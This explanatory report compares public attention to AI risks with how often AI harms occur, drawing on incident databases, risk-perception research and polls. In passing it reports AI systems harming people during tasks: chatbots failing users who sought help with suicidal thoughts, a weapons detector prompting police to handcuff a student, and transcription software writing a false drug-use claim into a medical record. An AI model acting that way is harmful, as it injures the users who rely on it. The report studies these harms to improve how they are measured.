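# Public attention to AI risks and how often AI harms occur: measuring the gap and forecasting with it

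## What does it mean for an AI risk to be talked about more than it happens?

Most people know the risks of artificial intelligence second-hand, from news stories, posts and surveys of what other people worry about. A risk can come up in those places much more or much less often than the harm occurs. Researchers who try to measure this gap borrow much of their method from epidemiology, where doctors have long had to estimate how common a disease is from reported cases. Reported cases of AI harm are probably a small fraction of the total, because few laws require anyone to report them.

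Self-driving cars in California are a useful exception because two separate lists record their mishaps. One is part of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms that contributors and editors assemble mostly from news articles. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles keeps the other, and it requires every company testing autonomous vehicles on public roads to report a collision within ten days or face penalties. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared the two lists for January 2019 to February 2025. The news-based list never had more than 4 self-driving incidents in a month, while the state's had as many as 22. The two lists also mostly peaked in different months. Their correlation was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relation, and shifting the series by up to six months to allow for late reporting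 did not produce a significant correlation.

The lists don't cover quite the same events, since the database includes some cases from outside California and the state's list may include collisions as minor as a scraped bumper that were a human driver's fault. Still, anyone who used the news to judge how self-driving cars were doing in a given month would have done little better than guess. When Abraham and colleagues sorted the months of each list into phases, such as "rapid expansion", the two lists matched 15.3% of the time, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance.

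### The terms

Salience is how much people notice and talk about a risk, whether in news coverage, web searches, social media posts or opinion polls. Even within one medium, it can rise by one measure and fall by another. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI harms. On the monitor's front page, the OECD noted that incidents seemed to be getting more media attention while shrinking as a share of all AI news. The amount of coverage and its share of AI news are both fair measures of salience, so anyone who claims that attention has risen should say which they mean.

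*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's vocabulary for the events themselves. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm. The harm can be injury to someone's physical or mental health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. A near miss, where harm could have occurred but didn't, is therefore a hazard.

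Some definitions of "incident" include near misses. The AI Incident Database counts any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, and it does not adjudicate every claim it records, according to Atherton and McGregor (2026) in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count near misses as incidents, and wrote that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. The choice of definition affects the count. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources for tens of thousands of "incidents" of AI models misbehaving, most of them not known to have harmed anyone in the real world. Under the OECD's definitions, most of those would be hazards at worst.

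### How events become records

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for a harm to occur: miles driven, conversations held, hours that an AI agent spends working. The occurrence rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, whether or not anyone reports them. The reporting probability is the chance that an event which did occur ends up in a given record. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw incident count mixes these three together. As a formula:

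**recorded incidents = exposure × occurrence rate × reporting probability**

The formula gives the number to expect on average, and it assumes that each record represents a distinct, real event. If a database lists one death under five headings, the formula doesn't hold until someone removes the duplicates.

The reporting probability is the factor that people forget. Mengesha and colleagues describe it as a funnel. Somebody has to be able to detect the harm and recognise it as a failure of AI. A record of it has to survive and reach a person willing to report it. The database has to pick up that report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. The effects of these six filters multiply, so if an event had a 70% chance of passing each one (an invented figure), only about 12% of events would end up in the database.

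Suppose a database records 4 cases of some harm in one year and 12 in the next, while use of the AI system doubles. The system may have become more dangerous, because recorded cases tripled and use only doubled. But the increase could also be explained by more reporting, if journalists took up the subject in the second year and the probability that a case was reported rose from 10% to 15%. Actual cases would then have risen from about 40 to about 80, in line with use.

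| | Year 1 | Year 2, if reporting improved | Year 2, if reporting stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 2 million | 2 million |
| Recorded cases | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Reporting probability | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| True cases | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| True cases per million uses | 40 | 40 | 60 |

If reporting improved, true cases went from 40 to 80, in step with use, and the occurrence rate did not change. If reporting stayed where it was, true cases went from 40 to 120 and the occurrence rate rose by half. The record is the same in both columns, so deciding between them requires a separate estimate of the reporting probability. Chance also matters with numbers this small. If use doubled and nothing else changed, sixteen independent cases would still split 4 and 12, or more heavily towards the second year, about one time in three.

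Real counts have the same problem. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), citing Stanford University's annual AI Index, reported that the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. If the reporting probability stayed the same, the average use of AI became less harmful if use grew by more than 55%, and more harmful if it grew by less. But the reporting probability also changes. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, described 109 records that the database added between February and April 2026. Some concerned events from other months, and the number of records rose because he had been running concentrated searches of Southeastern European and Balkan news for incidents that the database had missed.

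Incident counts can also understate harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, notes that public interest in AI brings more reports into the database, while an AI failure that has become routine may no longer make the news. The paper's guess, which is not based on measurement, is that the second effect heavily dominates. If that is right, harm is growing faster than the rising counts show.

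News coverage adds a fourth factor, the number of stories per recorded incident. Abraham and colleagues analysed 75 self-driving incidents with 565 reports, and 296 deepfake incidents (faked images, audio or video of people) with 1,114 reports. Each self-driving incident had about 7.5 reports on average, and each deepfake incident about 3.8. As a result, there were about four times as many deepfake incidents as self-driving incidents, but only about twice as many reports of them. The two sets cover somewhat different years, but they still show that story counts can misstate how common one kind of incident is relative to another.

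Sometimes the extra factor outweighs everything else. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or had failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one distinct case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

### Total harm, harm per use and the worst case

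People arguing about whether an AI risk is "growing" often treat three questions as one: how many people the technology harms, how dangerous each use is, and how bad the worst case would be. One of these can increase while another decreases.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US users of the same chatbots had about 4 million conversations in 2024 in which they sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and about 12 million in 2025. The chatbot responded badly, in the sense above, in roughly 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. The number of bad responses therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7, while the share of these conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about a third. A newspaper could accurately report either that chatbots were failing more suicidal people than ever or that they had become much safer.

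The estimates are rough. They apply percentages that OpenAI published about ChatGPT to every other chatbot in the country. After allowing for error, Mengesha and colleagues gave only 58.6% weight to the conclusion that use was growing while harm per use fell. A bad response also doesn't necessarily injure anyone, and it is unknown how many of those 4 million conversations did lasting damage.

Harm per use is also hard to measure. Abraham and colleagues found that the number of self-driving incidents in the news-based database stayed flat from December 2020 to November 2024, while incidents per million autonomous miles drifted downward, though not significantly (p = 0.274). Even a significant decline could have come from either safer cars or journalists losing interest, because recorded incidents per mile equal the rate at which incidents occur multiplied by the probability that they are reported.

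Incident counts also ignore how severe each harm is, so a thousand embarrassing chatbot answers and one fatal crash count as 1,001 incidents. Perset and Aranda define a serious AI incident as one that involves, for example, a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They define an AI disaster as a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an explainer on these definitions, treats risk as a function of both probability and severity, and lists reversibility and the number of people affected among the factors that make one harm worse than another. A harm that rarely occurs can therefore still be a high risk, and it may deserve far more attention than its frequency alone would justify if the worst case is bad enough.

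### Why attention and frequency come apart

A kind of event gets talked about out of proportion to how often it happens when the same quality that gets it recorded also gets it retold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fatal robotaxi crash has a 95% chance of being recorded and, if recorded, leads to 50 stories, while a dented bumper has a 5% chance and leads to one. On average, each fatal crash then produces 950 times as much coverage as each dented bumper. A reader who judges by coverage will greatly overestimate the share of collisions that are fatal.

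Public attention to a harm falls short of how often it happens when there is no single event to write about. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 child-related AI incidents from public collections, names growing dependency, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional trouble as harms that such records probably undercount, because they rarely produce a distinct event. Poverty and language can also keep harms from being reported. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. Nobody affected has the money to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the system before anyone has identified the pattern, so the harm gets no public attention however many people it hurt.

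Some of the most discussed AI risks concern events that have never occurred. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) mentions warnings from current and former AI company researchers that the technology could wipe out humanity by 2030. The lack of past cases doesn't show that this attention is excessive, since people who live below a cracked dam are right to talk about it before it breaks. The amount of discussion doesn't show that the risk is real, either. Abraham and colleagues label a harm with no recorded cases "absence of evidence", as distinct from evidence of absence, and the case for or against worrying about it has to rest on something other than a count.

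Forecasters need these distinctions because some questions are about recorded incidents and others are about the harms themselves. The answer to "How many incidents will the AI Incident Database add next year?" depends on every factor in the formula, including how much time the database's editors spend reading Balkan newspapers. "How many people will AI systems injure next year?" depends only on exposure and the occurrence rate. Using a number from the first question to answer the second introduces an error set by the reporting probability, which could easily be tenfold.

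## Why do people judge a risk by how often they hear of it?

Most people don't know how many murders or robotaxi crashes happen, so they often judge how common such events are by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, called this the availability heuristic. It is a sensible shortcut most of the time, since common events are usually easier to remember than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes the examples easy to recall.

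In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants appears more often as the first or third letter of a word. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. Words that start with K, for example, come to mind much faster than words with K as the third letter, such as "make". In another experiment, people heard a recorded list of 39 names, with 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 listeners who compared the two groups, 80 wrongly said that the list had more names of the sex with the famous people. Other listeners, asked to write down the names, recalled about 12 of the 19 famous ones but only about 8 of the 20 others. News coverage could similarly make a hazard easier to recall without the hazard being any more common.

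Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when a disaster has never happened, and people have no examples to recall, they try to imagine a story that leads to it and judge it likely if a convincing story comes easily. They offered this as speculation and did not test it. Their example was a film about an accidental nuclear war, which might make such a war seem more likely to anyone who had just watched it. Relying on what comes easily to mind can also make people underestimate a risk. Tversky and Kahneman quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains seemed to treat the worst flood they had recently seen as the worst they needed to worry about.

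### Guessing what people die of

Causes of death are a good test of the idea because governments count them. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) made 106 pairs from 41 causes. For each pair, they asked which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely. The respondents were 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group whose members the researchers considered among the best-informed people in town.

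On average, the students chose correctly in 71% of the pairs and the League members in 77%. Both groups were usually right when one cause was at least twice as common as the other, but they made some large mistakes. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members picked strokes. Most students also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, when asthma killed about 20 times as many.

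Lichtenstein and colleagues then asked other students to estimate the number of deaths directly. As a reference point, they told one group that road accidents killed 50,000 people a year and another that electrocution killed 1,000. The table gives the geometric mean of each group's estimates and how often the local newspaper reported deaths from each cause over 184 days.

| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Estimate, road accident hint | Estimate, electrocution hint | Newspaper reports |
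|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 | 36 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 | 278 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 | 0 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 | 91,285 | 715 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 | 49 |

People made two errors that popular accounts often confuse. They guessed too high for rare causes of death and too low for common ones, and they gave some causes higher numbers than others that were about as common. Both groups of students guessed less than half the true number for homicide, although people are often said to overestimate it. They overestimated homicide only relative to their other guesses. The group with the road accident hint gave it about twice the number that their general pattern predicted for a cause that common, and gave diabetes about a third of the predicted number.

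The newspaper's coverage was skewed in a similar direction. It reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicides were more common, and in six months it never mentioned a death from diabetes or breast cancer. How often the newspaper reported a cause of death also predicted the second kind of error in the direct estimates better than any other single measure Lichtenstein and colleagues tried.

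Combs and Slovic (1979), in *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death*, compared the Oregon paper with one from New Bedford, Massachusetts, to check whether the Oregon paper was unusual, and found much the same bias in both. Disease killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but accidents got more than three times as many articles. Homicides also got about three times as many articles as disease. People tended to give higher estimates for causes of death that got more coverage, even after Combs and Slovic allowed for the true number of deaths.

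Knowing about the problem did not help people correct it. Lichtenstein and colleagues showed students 19 badly misjudged pairs with the earlier, mistaken answers and asked them to do better. Some students also read an explanation of how publicity and vivid memories distort such judgments. Among those who read it, 53.8% of the new answers were closer to the truth than the old ones, compared with 52.4% among the other students. Forecasters should therefore not assume that reading about the availability heuristic is enough to avoid it.

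News coverage of causes of death is still far out of proportion to the number of people they kill. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of those deaths and got 7% of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. Coverage was similar across the three outlets, despite their different politics. Calvin Isch, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, found the same pattern in 823,406 articles from 1999 to 2020. As Gardiner and Allan report in *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*, there was one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, and 36 articles for every death from terrorism.

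In the Our World in Data comparison, terrorism's share of *New York Times* coverage was over 18,000 times its share of deaths. This is the comparison's most striking number, and also its least reliable. In a methods paper of the same name, Acisu (2025) explains that the article count includes stories about terrorism in conflicts, while the death count covers only the United States, where terrorists killed 16 people that year. Stories about the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 would thus have raised the ratio, even though the deaths in that attack were not counted. The ratio also depends heavily on the year. With the nearly 3,000 deaths of 2001 and the same share of coverage, it would have been about 100. When a hazard kills few people in most years and thousands in a bad one, almost any amount of attention can look excessive if it is compared with deaths in a single quiet year.

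### Do people learn about risks from the news or from people they know?

The evidence that the media overrepresent dramatic risks has held up much better than the evidence that people misjudge those risks as a result. In *The perception of dramatic risks: Biased media, but unbiased minds*, Pachur reanalysed the 1978 data together with later replications. The media overrepresented dramatic causes of death in every dataset, but only the original data reliably showed people overestimating dramatic causes and underestimating undramatic ones. Across all the datasets combined, the evidence favoured no such difference.

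People may judge a risk by the cases they remember among people they know. *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005) tested four possible ways of deciding which of two risks kills more people, to see which best predicted people's actual choices. Two did about equally well. In one, a person counts the cases they can remember among family, friends and acquaintances, and chooses the risk with more of them. In the other, a person relies on a rough sense of how often each risk occurs, which overestimates rare risks and underestimates common ones. *How Do People Judge Risks* (Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann, 2012) later found that cases in people's own social circles predicted their judgments best, while cases they encountered in the media played a negligible role.

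People who judge a risk by how many of their acquaintances it has killed are still using the availability heuristic, but with a better sample than the news. Most adults know somebody who died of heart disease and nobody who died in a tornado, which roughly matches the national statistics. Even in the 1978 study, participants' ratings of how many people they knew who had died of each cause had a correlation of 0.82 with the true number of deaths. Newspaper coverage was only poorly correlated with the true number.

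Counting acquaintances who have suffered a harm doesn't help people judge its risk when the harm is so rare that they know no victims, or when the victims don't talk about it. Few people know anyone who has died because of an AI system, so most can't compare two such dangers this way. The news may therefore affect beliefs about AI more than beliefs about diabetes. This is a guess, since the studies of deaths did not test it.

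A correlation between news coverage and belief doesn't show that the coverage caused the belief. In a 2024 survey by the Pew Research Center, which Our World in Data cites, 33% of Americans who often got local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10% of those who rarely did. The news may have frightened them, but frightened people may also look for more crime news, and people in dangerous neighbourhoods have good reason both to follow it and to worry. Editors also choose stories with readers in mind, so readers' existing fears can lead to coverage. Journalists and readers may both find a murder memorable simply because it is a murder. Allowing for the true number of deaths, as Combs and Slovic did, removes only the explanation based on actual danger.

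An experiment can give better evidence, because the researcher decides who sees what. Sjöberg and Engelberg (2010) showed people films about dramatic risks. Some viewers then rated the risk higher and others rated it lower, and the changes had faded ten days later. One film is much less exposure than years of headlines, but the result gives little support to the idea that a vivid story reliably leaves people more afraid.

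### How attention feeds on itself

Hearing about a risk may affect people's judgment more when many others are talking about it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran described how this happens in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). A person who knows little about a danger notices that others are worried and takes their worry as evidence. When that person repeats the claim, the next listener has one more apparent reason to believe it, though nobody has learned anything new about the danger. Some of those who doubt the claim keep quiet, because dismissing it would make them look callous or foolish. The opinions people express then become more one-sided than the ones they hold, which persuades still more people. Activists, politicians or companies that benefit from the belief can speed up the process, and Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs.

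The fear of poisoned Halloween sweets is an example. In 1964 a woman on Long Island gave steel wool and dog biscuits to children she thought too old for trick-or-treating, and nobody was hurt. A *New York Times* article in 1970 warned that the holiday's treats might bring children "more horror than happiness", and local television stations repeated such warnings through the 1980s. In a 1985 ABC News and *Washington Post* poll, 60% of parents said they feared their children would be injured or killed by tampered sweets. The sociologist Joel Best searched newspapers back to 1958 and found fewer than 90 cases that might have been real tampering. The authorities at first blamed strangers for five children's deaths, but investigations confirmed none of those suspicions.

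Social pressure can also hide a serious risk. In the early years of AIDS, stigma discouraged people from speaking about the disease, and many thought it got less attention than it deserved. Campaigners then raised awareness and won funding. They were what Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs, and they were publicising a real danger.

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, also examined what people do once they are worried. News of an accident passes through scientists, journalists, officials, campaign groups and friends. Each of them selects some details and adds an interpretation, so the risk can seem larger or smaller than it did in the original news. People then avoid a product, sue its maker or demand new rules. Those reactions harm businesses that had nothing to do with the accident, and they lead to more news coverage. The partial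 meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 caused no detectable deaths, but it was very costly for the nuclear industry as a whole, not just for the company that ran the plant.

The framework describes such cases well, but it is difficult to prove wrong, because after the event one can call a large reaction amplification and a small one attenuation. To say that society amplified a risk, one also needs to know how large the risk was, and nobody knows this for most AI harms.

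Both accounts are also open to the objection that the public may know about harms missing from the statistics. Residents of Flint, Michigan, complained about their tap water for more than a year from 2014 while officials assured them it was safe. Independent tests then found dangerous levels of lead. Anyone who had compared the residents' concern with the official record before those tests would have mistaken their concern for panic.

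People may also be right about how many deaths a risk usually causes and still worry about something else. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979), in *Rating the Risks*, found that students and members of the League of Women Voters rated nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, yet estimated that it caused the fewest deaths in an average year. They were worried about an exceptionally bad year. Slovic (1987), in *Perception of Risk*, added that an accident can matter because of what it reveals about future risk. A train crash reveals little new about trains, but even a harmless accident in a poorly understood system may mean that worse ones are possible. On that view, a lot of attention to a minor AI failure could be reasonable if the failure shows that the system can do something nobody knew it could do.

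Kuran and Sunstein wanted expert bodies to rank risks by their expected costs, so that cascades would not determine policy. Slovic gives more weight to the public's priorities, including that people may dread one kind of death more than another. Better counts would not end this disagreement, because it is partly about values. But they can correct a factual error about how often something happens, such as the one a cascade spread about Halloween sweets.

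### What people fear from AI

Polls about AI mostly measure worry, and the kind they measure depends on the wording. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited, more concerned, or equally both. Half were more concerned, up from 37% in 2021, and 10% were more excited. The question doesn't mention any particular harm, so the answers can't show whether people had deepfakes, unemployment or their children's homework in mind.

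When a poll names a specific harm, a large share of people usually say they are concerned about it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77% that it could be used to stir up political chaos. YouGov found that summer that about four in ten were at least somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI would end the human race. People can be concerned about something they consider very unlikely, as most people who buy fire insurance are, so these figures don't measure how probable people think the harms are, let alone how often they occur.

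Asking people which harms they have encountered themselves is more useful for this purpose. *How Do People Feel About AI?* (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, reports on a survey of 3,513 UK residents from late 2024. Two-thirds said they had encountered some form of AI-related harm at least a few times. False information was the most common at 61%, followed by financial fraud and deepfakes at 58% each.

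If those answers are accurate, tens of millions of British adults have encountered AI harms, while the AI Incident Database records only a few hundred incidents a year worldwide. But a person who scrolled past a fake video of a politician could fairly answer yes without having been hurt by it. The answers also depend on people recognising AI when they see it. In Pew's June 2025 survey, 53% of Americans had little or no confidence that they could tell whether something was made by AI or a person. Some British respondents will have blamed AI for an ordinary scam, and others will have fallen for an AI-generated one without noticing. The British survey shows that many people are familiar with some AI harms, but it doesn't show how often those harms occur.

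### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics of extinction warnings accept that people can worry about several things, but argue that attention is limited, so readers who see many news stories about AI wiping out humanity will care less about biased hiring software or faked videos. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, then measured their concern about different dangers.

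The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, as the availability heuristic would predict, but did not make them less concerned about present harms. Participants worried much more about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, so the result can't be explained by worried people choosing worrying news.

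It doesn't refute all of the critics' argument. Extinction warnings could still displace other harms in newspapers and parliamentary committees, even if they don't displace them in readers' minds. Survey respondents can say they are very concerned about five things as easily as about one, but a newspaper has a limited number of reporters, and a committee that spends a morning on extinction can't spend the same morning on hiring software.

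## What do AI incident databases record, and what do they miss?

The shortage of reporters also limits which AI harms can be counted, because nearly every entry in the public databases begins as a news story. Most published figures come from two of these databases, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Human editors run the AIID, while AIM relies mostly on language models, so the two contain different kinds of errors.

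### How an event gets into a database

Anyone can send the AIID a news article, court filing or social media post through a web form. An editor then decides whether it describes an incident and whether that incident already has an entry. When Mengesha and colleagues counted in 2026, the database had received 5,866 submissions. Just 123 named contributors sent 4,932 of them, and an unknown number of anonymous contributors sent the rest. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some set up keyword alerts or use Google Translate to search the foreign press.

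Fewer than 123 people submit most of the reports. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted one. The most frequent contributors were current or former editors of the database. The bar for inclusion is also fairly low, since the AIID advises contributors to record a harm if they can make a "plausible argument" that it occurred. Whether an event is recorded therefore depends a good deal on what a few frequent contributors read.

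AIM works on a much larger scale. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these groups a day concern AI. A small language model discards those that seem unrelated to harm, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article, and AIM uses the majority label for the event, so if two of an event's three articles are classified as hazards, AIM records the event as a hazard.

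Another model uses three articles from prominent outlets to write the title and summary and fill in details such as the country and type of harm. It also checks whether the new event is the same as any of the ten most similar ones already in AIM. The OECD does not check whether the articles are accurate.

AIM collects articles about an event for only four days. The OECD chose this window to catch the peak of coverage and warns that later articles will probably be recorded as a separate event. This is a serious weakness for counting, because a bad accident can return to the news when investigators report, when the family sues and when the case comes to trial.

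Researchers often use two other collections. The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) selects its own cases, mostly from the news, and covers controversies as well as incidents. The MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts the AIID's incidents by type of risk and doesn't collect its own, so if both show the same increase, that is only one piece of evidence.

For some subjects, the choice of database greatly affects how many incidents a search finds. Of the 1,331 child-related incidents in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, 1,143 came from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID.

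### What the totals count

The AIID held 962 incidents on 10 March 2025, when Richards and colleagues downloaded it. By 27 July 2026, less than 17 months later, it had grown by two-thirds to 1,597 (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026, *The AI incident disclosure shadow*).

AIM is several times larger than the AIID. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM, at a time when the AIID had 1,460 incidents. Estimates of AIM's growth rate vary. *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* reported that it was adding about 330 reports a month in 2025. The OECD's page gives two averages for incidents and hazards combined, about 10 a day and 30 a day, without explaining the difference. Only the lower average, about 300 a month, is close to the reported 330.

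Annual figures need more care than these totals, because the AI Incident Database keeps adding old events. Anyone who repeats the Stanford AI Index's counts for 2024 and 2025 at a later date should expect different numbers. In late September 2026, the five newest entries on the database's front page included one about a Kansas police lieutenant arrested in 2022 for using a licence-plate reader system to track his estranged wife, and another about a knife attack on three small boys in Zürich in October 2024. Counts of 2024 incidents made before September 2026 could not have included the Zürich attack.

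The date in a database may be when a harm came to light rather than when it began. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared the two dates wherever records gave both. The database's date was a median of 117 days after the harm began, and in a quarter of cases it was more than 485 days after. A jump in one year's count may therefore partly reflect harm that began a year or two earlier.

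A single entry can also cover many harms. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care and the government resigned, but the database has only one entry for the whole scandal. Another entry covers a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. The editors could have made an entry for each victim, but the available reports often don't describe the cases separately. Separate entries would also be impractical for a chatbot that gives the same bad answer to thousands of people.

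AIM has the opposite problem because its four-day window can split one harm into several entries. It also includes composite stories, which cover a general problem instead of a particular event. When Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for cases of chatbots and self-harm, most of the results were duplicates or composite stories.

Human editing doesn't keep all composite stories out of the AIID. The same search there returned 12 matching entries for 2025: six about individual people, three about safety tests in which someone deliberately provoked a chatbot into a bad response, and three composites. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate how many harms the 12 entries contained, and it put the total between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that came from two of the composites, one of them based on OpenAI's own statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.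 The same method gave a total of two for 2024, so the estimate rose at least five-thousandfold in a year, almost entirely because of those two entries.

Allmendinger and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to clean up the records. They used language models to discard AIM reports in which no harm occurred or AI played no part, and then to merge duplicates across AIM, AIAAIC and the AIID. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, of which 6,129 came from AIM. AIM had listed 9,218 incidents by its own count earlier that year, so the cleaning seems to have removed about a third of them. That share is not AIM's error rate, because some of the removed incidents were real events that the other two databases also recorded.

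AIM's recent figures are also hard to compare with its older ones because its method for deciding what counts as an incident changed. It used traditional machine learning until November 2024 and has used language models since. The OECD is applying the new method to the older entries, but late in 2026 its page still described that work as under way. Until it is finished, an increase between 2023 and 2025 could come from more incidents, more news coverage or a classifier that labels more events as incidents, and the totals alone don't show which. A forecaster who needs a trend should start it after November 2024.

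Mengesha and colleagues argue that so many AI harms go unreported that even a database that counts some of them twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. This is likely true for common harms such as deepfake scams, but it is a riskier assumption for rare ones, where a few duplicates or unproven allegations could make up most of the count. Getting a true lower bound requires reading the entries and counting only the verified, distinct cases.

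The number of reports attached to each incident is also an unreliable measure of public attention. Richards and colleagues counted 4,743 reports for their 962 incidents, about five each, ranging from 1 to 58. Each report is an article that somebody submitted and an editor accepted. An event that made headlines in hundreds of newspapers may have only a handful of reports because the contributor thought that was enough, while an obscure one may have dozens because an editor took an interest in it. Older incidents have also had more time to collect reports. Richards and colleagues warn that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics in general. The earlier comparison of self-driving and deepfake incidents by reports per incident is therefore only a rough guide to which got more press. Counting articles in a news archive would be a better test.

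### Two harms and six filters

Mengesha and colleagues' funnel has six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. Two cases show how differently a dramatic harm and a diffuse one pass through them. In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Rebecca Green, an Australian patient, agreed to let AI software transcribe her appointment with a urologist, and the software reportedly added a false claim to her medical record that she used psychedelic mushrooms.

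The student could hardly miss the harm, but patients may never read their own records, so many errors in them could go unnoticed. The harm at the school was also easy to trace to the detector, because the police were responding to its alert. But a false sentence in a medical note looks like the doctor's mistake, especially to a patient who has forgotten about the software. An armed police response also leaves records, whereas a clinic that finds a false sentence may delete it, possibly leaving no trace that the software wrote it.

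Disclosure depends on whether somebody is willing to talk. The student had nothing to be embarrassed about, and other people at the school knew what had happened. A patient who goes to the press has to talk publicly about a urology appointment and an accusation of drug use. The story then has to appear somewhere that a contributor or a news service will find it. A gun alert at a school over a bag of crisps is likely to attract coverage, whereas a complaint to a clinic usually goes no further.

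Both cases fall within the databases' scope, but a false note that a doctor corrects before anyone acts on it might not. The AIID could include it as a near harm, and it would probably be a hazard under the OECD's definitions.

Green's case passed all six filters, and the AIID listed it in September 2026, but one entry is very little evidence of how many other patients have false sentences in their records. The filters can also greatly distort comparisons between harms. Suppose a dramatic harm has a 95% chance of passing each filter and a diffuse harm has a 40% chance (both figures are invented). The database would then record 74% of the dramatic harms and 0.4% of the diffuse ones. If the two were equally common, it would contain about 180 dramatic cases for every diffuse one.

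Attribution can also fail for well-known events. The AIID's entry on the Zürich attack rests on a news report about the indictment nearly two years later, which described how the attacker had used ChatGPT to plan it. There may be other well-known crimes in which nobody has looked at the suspect's chat history. Even when somebody has, it is hard to say what the AI contributed. Paeth and colleagues point out that blaming an AI system means claiming that the harm would not have occurred without it, and that sometimes nobody can determine whether that is true.

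Mengesha and colleagues expect the filters to favour sudden, novel harms to English-speaking people who have money and are willing to complain. They expect a moderate chance of inclusion for algorithmic bias cases that reach the courts and for terrorism cases, which governments may keep quiet for national security reasons. They expect slow harms to poor or remote communities to have the lowest chance. These are informed judgments about how reporting works, and nobody has measured the size of each bias. That would require a second list of the same harms, like the one California keeps for self-driving cars, but most harms have no such list.

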